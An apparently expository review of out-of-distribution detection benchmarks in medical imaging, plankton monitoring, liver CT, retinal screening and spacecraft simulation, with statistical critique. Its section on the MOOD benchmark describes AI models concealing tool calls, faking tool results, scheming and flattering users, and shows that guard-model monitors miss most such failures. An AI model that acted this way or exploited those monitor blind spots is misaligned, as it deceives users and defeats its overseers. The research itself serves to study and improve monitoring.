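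The four detectors that rank highest on ImageNet are the bottom four on medical images. A hospital that chose ASH for its ImageNet score would have a detector that scores 23 points lower than ViM on medical images.

Overconfidence explains part of the reversal. The surgical network's average top probability was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments absent from its training data. Detectors based on the network's outputs therefore averaged an AUROC of 34% on those images, far below chance.

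The designers suggest that medical images may form tighter groups of features because they vary less than everyday photographs and fall into fewer classes. This would help distance-based scores, but they leave the question for future research. The networks were also fairly weak classifiers, with F1 scores between 74% and 82% on familiar data. Better classifiers are usually better detectors, so more accurate networks might have helped MSP.

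Mahalanobis distance combined over several layers averaged 96%, much better than the detectors in the table, but the designers warn that this result may be misleading. Early layers respond to colours and edges, so they can reveal a different scanner or stain. The detector was nearly perfect on slides that differed in cancer type, species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on slides from the same scanner and institution as the training data, where only the cancer type differed. It also needs OOD examples to set its layer weights, and the benchmark takes these from the near-OOD datasets used in the test. A hospital would not have such examples of a shift it had yet to encounter.

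Averages also hide large differences between tasks. ViM's near-OOD AUROC was 98% on brain scans but 63% on tissue slides. On surgical images, it scored 81% on the near sets and 55% on the supposedly easier far sets. One of those far sets shows bowel polyps, which the network confidently classified as "no instrument". If no instrument is visible, that classification is correct, and the label rule would not require the detector to flag the image.

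### Rare plankton and bubbles

Marine biologists use automatic cameras to count plankton, but the cameras also photograph bubbles, debris and species the classifier wasn't trained on. Han, He and colleagues built a benchmark from images collected in Daya Bay in southern China for *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025). They trained networks on 54 categories that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish, which can block a power plant's cooling system. The near-OOD images come from 26 categories of rarer or less important plankton, and the far-OOD images come from 12 categories of bubbles, particles and fragments.

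All 92 categories come from one collection, so a detector can rely less on differences between cameras than in earlier plankton studies. Han and colleagues added a second far group from seven unrelated collections, including house numbers and everyday objects. The table shows AUROC in percent for six of their 22 detectors.

| Detector | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
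| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 94.85 | 95.17 | 98.13 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |
| MSP | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
| ASH | 91.86 | 91.89 | 74.20 |

ViM does well again, which makes it a reasonable first candidate for a new scientific application. But its near-OOD lead over MSP is less than two points here, compared with more than 27 on the medical images. MSP was nearly useless on those images and is quite good here, so a detector's score in one field is a poor predictor of its score in another.

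The plankton scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues tested nine networks and reported each detector's score on the network where it did best on the test data. For the energy detector, that network was a transformer in the two far columns and a convolutional network in the near column. A monitoring station that used one network for everything might not get both results.

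The threshold matters too, because biologists don't want to lose the species they are monitoring. When ViM kept 95% of the target plankton, it also accepted 14% of the bubbles and particles. Keeping 99% raised that share to 46%. Even 14% can be a burden, because unwanted images greatly outnumber useful ones at sea. If 5% of the images showed target plankton and the rest showed bubbles and particles, only about a quarter of the accepted images would be useful.

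Han and colleagues conclude that existing detectors can make large-scale plankton monitoring reliable and safe, but their experiments don't show this. Although they note that the same species can look quite different at another place or time, they did not hold out a site or season to test this, the way WILDS holds out cameras and hospitals.

### Routine scans from a working hospital system

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, studied a model already deployed at a cancer centre to outline the liver on CT scans. They used 400 routine scans from the centre's own database and 100 from an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. Three readers judged each outline, and it counted as a failure if a majority said it needed major editing. There were 13 failures among the internal scans and 5 among the external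 ones.

The best detector, which the researchers designed themselves, compares the liver outlines drawn by five versions of the model. For each pair of outlines, it measures the share of the liver's surface on which the two agree to within 2 mm. It flags the scan if the average across pairs is low. The researchers set all thresholds using data from 400 other patients.

| Score | Internal failures caught | Good internal outlines flagged | External failures caught | Good external outlines flagged |
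|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface agreement | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |
| MSP | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |

MSP was often the best score for finding a classifier's errors, but it did poorly here. On one failed scan, a map of MSP values highlighted the areas the model had missed, so reducing the map to one number per scan may have lost useful information.

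All three scores raised more false alarms on external scans than on internal ones. Surface agreement flagged the 18 failures and about 68 good outlines in total, so roughly one flag in five was correct. That may be acceptable if checking an outline takes little time.

The perfect detection rate also depends on how the readers defined failure. The most experienced radiologist, judging alone, would have rated 10% of the internal outlines and 12% of the external ones as failures, or about 52 in all.

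The study was retrospective, so it shows that the detector would have flagged these failures, but not that a warning would have led a doctor to correct them. A single PubMed search for prospective or multi-site studies found none in which an OOD detector changed the number of clinical errors. The search may have missed one, but Bennett and colleagues also describe direct tests of failure detection as rare.

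Researchers often infer a clinical benefit from a detection score. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar scans and suggests that clinics could use the score to tell them apart. *Adaptive Gating and Focal Debiasing for robust few-shot retinal disease classification* (2026) says its 4.5% improvement in AUROC addresses a critical requirement for clinical deployment. The test used a single protocol for photographing the eye, and the paper calls for multicentre studies with varied equipment.

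### What a rejected image costs

A field study in Thailand shows what can happen after a system refuses an input. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that were trying out a Google system. The system checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

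According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, who could wait ten weeks for a result. Google's system was expected to deliver one in ten minutes. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. This filter differs from the detectors in the benchmarks, but it is similarly meant to stop the network from answering when its answer may be unreliable.

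Nurses often took the photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs. They were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease and thought the referral unnecessary.

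The team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey, but it took up the time of the specialists whose shortage had motivated the project.

Accepting every image would not have been safe, because some people with unusable images have retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) reports on 3,567 people whose first screening images were unusable. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had unusable images. The proportions in Thailand could be quite different.

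People also disagree about which images are usable. In the Kenyan study *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader rejected 105 images, and the other two graders both accepted 30 of them. A quality filter therefore cannot match every clinician's judgement.

Rejections may also be most common where specialist care is least available. In a Temple University study that MDedge covered in 2024, photographs from primary care practices were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics, which had trained photographers.

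*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the Thai system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked every image as a precaution caught 84.8%. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable images. The trial is good evidence that the classifier works in practice, but it was not designed to show whether rejecting images prevented errors.

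### What a safety case needs from a detector

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the performance metrics researchers usually optimise are not enough to support one. The paper begins with the operational domain, the conditions the system is meant to work in. For a self-driving car, the domain might exclude snow.

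Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, H the operational domain, and C the set of inputs on which the network is certain. Their two requirements for the detector are

$$A \subseteq H \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \subseteq C$$

The detector must flag anything outside the operational domain and anything on which the network is uncertain. The whole system must also keep its error rate on accepted inputs below a limit ε:

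$$P(\text{wrong answer} \mid x \in A) < \varepsilon$$

Under these requirements, a detector must flag different inputs than it would in a detection benchmark. If the operational domain excludes snow, it must flag a snowy road even if the training data contained many snowy roads. It must also flag an ordinary picture of a cat if the network is unsure of its answer, though most benchmarks would count that as a false alarm.

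Even a perfectly calibrated network can be wrong more often than ε allows, so Cheng and colleagues prefer direct evidence about the error rate among accepted inputs.

Cheng and colleagues admit that a formal proof would be difficult and recommend statistical tests on field data. A carmaker could first sell the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature and record a year of driving in all conditions. Engineers could then check how often the detector accepts images from outside the domain planned for self-driving. The domain has to be defined by things a camera can see, such as weather. If the domain were "Munich", the detector would have to tell Munich from other German cities, which they consider unlikely to work.

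Certainty is harder to test because a network can be confidently wrong. One suggestion is to make small random changes to an input and see how the network answers the altered copies. Kalita and Singh's results give some reason for caution, since the stability of these answers added little to what softmax confidence already showed about errors on unaltered images.

A detector that flags every input satisfies both set conditions, because the set of inputs it accepts is empty and the empty set is contained in every set. Cheng and colleagues treat "uncertain" as a correct output. That makes sense for a car that can stop safely, but in the Thai clinics each one meant another appointment. A practical safety case also needs a limit on how often the detector may flag inputs and a plan for what people will do with the flagged ones.

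### How many failures does the evidence require?

Suppose a detector catches every failure in a test. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero. If the n failures are independent, the probability of missing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

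| Failures tested, with none missed | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 18 | 17% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

The liver detector caught all 18 failures, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%. The five external failures alone are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Bennett and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the detection rate, but only because they calculated it by repeatedly resampling the test scans. The detector missed no failures in those scans, so no resample could contain a miss.

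Showing a miss rate below 1% would require about 300 failures with none missed. At the observed failure rates, readers would have to review about 10,000 internal scans (3%) or 6,000 external scans (5%) to find that many. A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6%. Bennett and colleagues add that updating the model may make the thresholds less reliable, so engineers would have to repeat the search for failures.

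Cheng and colleagues want to limit the error rate among accepted inputs, which is easier to bound because every accepted scan counts as a trial. The liver detector accepted about 414 scans with no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate, compared with a rate of 3.6% without the detector.

That lower figure holds only if the model fails as rarely in future as it did in the test. If it failed on 20% of scans at a new hospital and the detector missed 15% of those failures, 3% of all scans would be undetected failures. A hospital that expects a large shift therefore still needs to know the miss rate.

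Both bounds also require independent cases. Bennett and colleagues used one scan per patient, which helps meet that requirement. The surgical task in *OpenMIBOOD* has 4,660 frames from only six operations, and many frames from the same operation will look alike. Three hundred of those frames would provide much weaker evidence than one frame from each of 300 operations.

Finally, the cases have to come from the shift that the system will meet. In the plankton benchmark, a Mahalanobis detector that kept 95% of the target plankton accepted almost none of the images from the seven unrelated collections, but on the same network it accepted 21% of the bubbles and particles and 45% of the other plankton. Correct flags on even thousands of house numbers would therefore be almost no evidence of how often the detector accepts bubbles.

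## Can these benchmarks be applied to language models and agents?

The plankton benchmark tests networks whose training categories are all known. But a large language model's training data covers much of the web, and developers seldom publish it, so outsiders usually can't check whether an input is unlike everything the model has seen. Collecting very rare objects doesn't solve the problem. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that such objects may not be new to the model and often have little practical relevance.

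"Out-of-distribution" therefore needs another reference point. Researchers have used a monitor's training data, inputs on which other models fail, and recordings of an agent working normally. The choice affects what a benchmark measures.

### Misbehaviour that a monitor has not seen

Companies that deploy language models often add a guard model, a second model that reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether guard models recognise kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their training data. Existing guard models have trained on vast safety datasets, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure, which became the test sets of their benchmark,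 MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution):

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, and the model complies.
- **Missing tools:** the model pretends that a software tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the model uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for and conceals it.
- **Insecure code:** the model writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful goal.
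- **Extreme sycophancy:** the model flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling:** the model steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

Feng and colleagues had a language model search a sample of the guard model's training data to check that it lacked these failures. The search flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the sampled conversations and each of the other failures in less than 3%. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model. If some are genuine, the controlling set is less novel than the others.

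Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the seven failures are new to the monitor but not OOD for the pretrained models they built it from, the same complication as with image networks pretrained on test classes. They argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training, and its low scores on several of the test sets support this.

Under the label rule, MOOD contains no new classes, because every conversation is either safe or unsafe and the guard model has learned both labels. The benchmark is therefore closer to failure detection than to ordinary OOD detection. A monitor gets credit for flagging unsafe conversations, and unfamiliarity is only evidence that a conversation may be unsafe.

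### What OOD detection adds

Feng and colleagues compared four sources of that clue:

- disagreement among five guard models, for which they used the highest of the five scores;
- perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly;
- Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, computed in the guard model's last layer;
- the answer of an instruction-following model when asked how certain it is about a conversation's safety.

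They add an OOD score to the guard model's score, with high values now meaning unsafe or unfamiliar:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Recall is the percentage of unsafe conversations flagged. The weight λ is the largest value that doesn't lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so choosing it requires no examples of the seven new failures. The threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for a guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last row is calculated from the rows for the seven new failures.

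| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
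| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The averages Feng and colleagues report are higher (38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors) because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. On only the new failures, the gain is slightly larger, about eight points, but the monitor still misses six in ten of them. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. The ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their outputs mostly matched.

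Feng and colleagues also say that a small guard model with OOD detection does better than one 20 times larger without it. This is barely true of the Qwen2.5 models. By the paper's own average, the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors reaches 36.7%, and the 32-billion version alone reaches 36.0%. The smaller one catches more jailbreaks and scheming, while the larger one catches more controlling conversations (86% against 74%). The claim is false for the Gemma 2 models, where the 2-billion version with both detectors reaches 34.8% and the 27-billion version alone reaches 40.4%. Even matching the larger model would be useful, though, because two small models, one for the guard score and one for perplexity, take much less compute to run than one very large model.

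### What the extra alarms cost

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the number of alarms people must review to find each failure does. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains one of the seven failures, and all seven are equally common. Among a million conversations, the guard model alone would catch about 31 of the 100 failures, and the combination would catch 39. Each monitor would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, which is more than 250 for every failure the combination catches.

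A stricter threshold might suit a service of that size, but it shrinks the benefit. When the monitors flag only 0.5% of safe conversations, average recall is 33.7% for the guard model alone and between 34.9% and 36.0% with perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both added. At 2%, recall is 44.1% for the guard model alone and 56.3% with Mahalanobis distance added. The comparison at 0.5% is rough because only about 11 of the 2,160 safe test conversations lie above that threshold.

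These false-alarm rates also apply only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a covariate shift. The guard model flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 10.9% when it used perplexity and 98.4% when it used Mahalanobis distance. If 1% of a million conversations were safe but equally unfamiliar, the Mahalanobis monitor would raise about 9,800 more false alarms, roughly doubling the total.

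Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector lowered that rate to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the failures. The repair takes little data once a developer knows which harmless conversations cause the false alarms. The experiment covers only one such group, but a service with users in many languages and professions would have to find many and add data for each.

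More varied training data is an alternative to OOD detection. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus examples of the other six. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, average recall on the held-out failure was 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model alone and 39% when it was combined with both OOD detectors. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%.

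Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two about tools. To allow for this, the researchers also trained six separate guard models, one with each of the other failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The model trained on all six failures together did much better than this group on scheming and hidden tool calls, and about the same or worse on most of the rest. The researchers conclude that training on varied failures does not reliably help with new ones. But their comparison favours the group, because each of its models wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%. The benefit of variety may therefore be larger than the researchers report.

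### New objects or hard ones?

Lin and colleagues treat an input to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as OOD if other models handle it poorly. They start with photographs and street scenes in which people have already labelled the objects. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well each picture fits the name of each object in it. Each model selects a picture and object name if it scores the pair below 0.05 or scores another name higher. The pair is "hard" if both models select it and "simple" if only one does. People then check samples of the selected pairs.

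The objects are common, but they tend to be marginal to the scene or look unusual. An example might be a parked car at the edge of a wedding photograph. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Each picture-object pair has two questions, one asking whether the object is in the picture and one asking whether it is not, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the ten models. Newer models have since overtaken them all.

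| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |

The drop is large for every model. Lin and colleagues say accuracy always falls from simple to hard pairs, but Qwen2.5-VL is more accurate on the hard ones.

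It is less clear that these pairs are OOD. For open models, Lin and colleagues report that very few of the selected pairs match anything in the training data. This would be evidence of novelty only if the ordinary pairs matched more often. For closed models, they can't inspect the training data, so they treat the drop in accuracy as evidence that the pairs are OOD. That reasoning is circular, because models also do badly on familiar inputs when the task is hard. In a related test on ordinary pairs, GPT-4o correctly said whether an object was present 95% of the time but gave the right number of objects only 48% of the time, even though the data was equally familiar in both cases.

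The choice of two scoring models has the same problem. Lin and colleagues tried using one to four and found that most of the tested models did worst on the pairs selected by two scoring models. They took this as a sign that this setup came closest to the tested models' true OOD inputs, but it could equally mean that it selects the hardest questions.

Step-by-step reasoning raised some scores without helping the models find the objects. When asked to work through the image before answering, Gemini improved from 63.5% to 73.5% on the hard pairs, and InternVL2 from 59.1% to 69.3%. But on questions that asked whether the object was present, Gemini fell from 65.9% to 65.1% and InternVL2 from 51.9% to 48.3%, so the whole gain came from questions that asked whether it was absent. No other model gained as much, and the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92% to 78%.

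Because Lin and colleagues select pairs by how badly models handle them, OODBench is better evidence about difficult views of common objects than about novelty. The difficulty is at least not specific to CLIP and BLIP-2, the models that scored the pairs. When Lin and colleagues replaced both with other models on one of the image collections, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points. Testing a self-driving car on pedestrians that models tend to overlook is useful even if the training data contained many similar pedestrians.

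### Faults in a simulated spacecraft

An agent's actions affect its later inputs, so a small fault can gradually lead it into unfamiliar situations. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained agent lands a spacecraft using four engine commands. Defining OOD is easier here because the researchers can record the agent running without faults, and they fit every detector on 30 such runs.

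They then introduce nine kinds of anomaly. Five alter the recorded sensor readings: noise, missing values, values shuffled over time, a sudden change in the range of values, and a delay. The other four act during the flight, because the agent's response is part of the effect. In one, an engine command gets stuck. In the other three, each movement becomes larger than it should be, either all the time, only when the main engine fires, or gradually.

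Each detector's score can also drift during a normal flight. One detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories separate, distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 81% even when there was no fault. The benchmark therefore compares each step after the fault begins with the same step of a fault-free run. This lowered the detector's average AUROC from 90% to 54%, so most of its apparent success had come from drift over time.

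The table gives averages over the nine anomalies. FPR@95 here is the share of normal steps flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, or 334 if no alarm comes before the end.

| Detector responds to | AUROC | FPR@95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting the next state (PEDM) | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
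| Unusual statistics over a short period | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| States that are rare in normal runs | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 |
| Disagreement between prediction models | 72.0% | 64.2% | 132 |
| Inputs that a network reconstructs poorly | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
| Separation of similar trajectories | 53.9% | 74.2% | 262 |
| Small deviations that add up (CUSUM) | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

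PEDM has the best AUROC but the longest delay. When all movements became larger, it raised its first alarm after 297 steps on average. The detector based on short-term statistics took only 27 steps and had nearly the same AUROC (89.9% against PEDM's 92.7%), so an operator trying to prevent a crash would prefer it.

Part of the difference comes from how the benchmark sets the thresholds. PEDM raises an alarm only when its score exceeds the highest score in held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores. A lower threshold would make PEDM raise alarms sooner but cause more false alarms.

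A useless detector can also have a short delay. One that raised an alarm at random on 5% of steps would raise its first after about 19 steps on average, sooner than any average in the table. A delay therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and FPR@95 doesn't provide that rate because it uses a different threshold.

The hardest anomaly to detect enlarged movements only when the main engine fired. PEDM had the best AUROC on it, 63.6%, but never raised an alarm in time. Difficulty also depends on settings the designer chooses. For the anomaly that enlarged movements generally, PEDM's AUROC rose from 60.8% to 92.7% as the severity setting increased from 0.1 to 0.8.

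All these results come from one agent in one simulation, with 20 test runs per anomaly. The agent observes only eight numbers and always does the same task. A language-model agent that browses the web and writes code behaves differently on every task, so 30 recordings would not cover its normal behaviour. Anyone designing a benchmark for such agents would first have to decide which new tasks count as normal.

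### Safety or general ability?

A high score on any of these benchmarks could simply reflect a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, propose a way to check. They collect the scores of many language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put each test on a common scale. They then find the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most (the first principal component). With B as the table of scaled scores and PC₁ as the weights, the capability score of model i is

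$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Across 26 chat models, a single capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in capability test results. Ren and colleagues then rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Correlations between the capability tests averaged 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

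Two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The correlations with the amount of computation used in training were almost the same. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

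A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they object to crediting safety research with gains that would have happened anyway. Effective robustness, a measure for image classifiers, serves a similar purpose by counting only accuracy above the usual trend. The correlation with capability also depends on which models researchers compare. It will tend to be higher among models that range from tiny to very large than among models of similar ability.

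For vision models, Ren and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. For the ten models in OODBench, accuracy on ordinary pairs can serve the same purpose. I calculated its rank correlation with accuracy on the other pairs from the published results, and it is 71% for the simple pairs and 13% for the hard ones. Both values are uncertain because there are only ten models and their accuracies on ordinary pairs all lie between 85% and 93%. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. Here it could come from the way the pairs were selected, so it doesn't show that the hard pairs are a better safety test.

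In MOOD, part of the score rises with model size. The average recall of the Qwen2.5 guard models increases from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both OOD detectors to the smallest model raises its recall by 7.4 points without a larger guard model. This is closer to the separate safety gain that Ren and colleagues want researchers to demonstrate. Neither approach helps much with insecure code. All six guard models, from both families, caught 0% of it, and adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both raised this to 3.2% at most.
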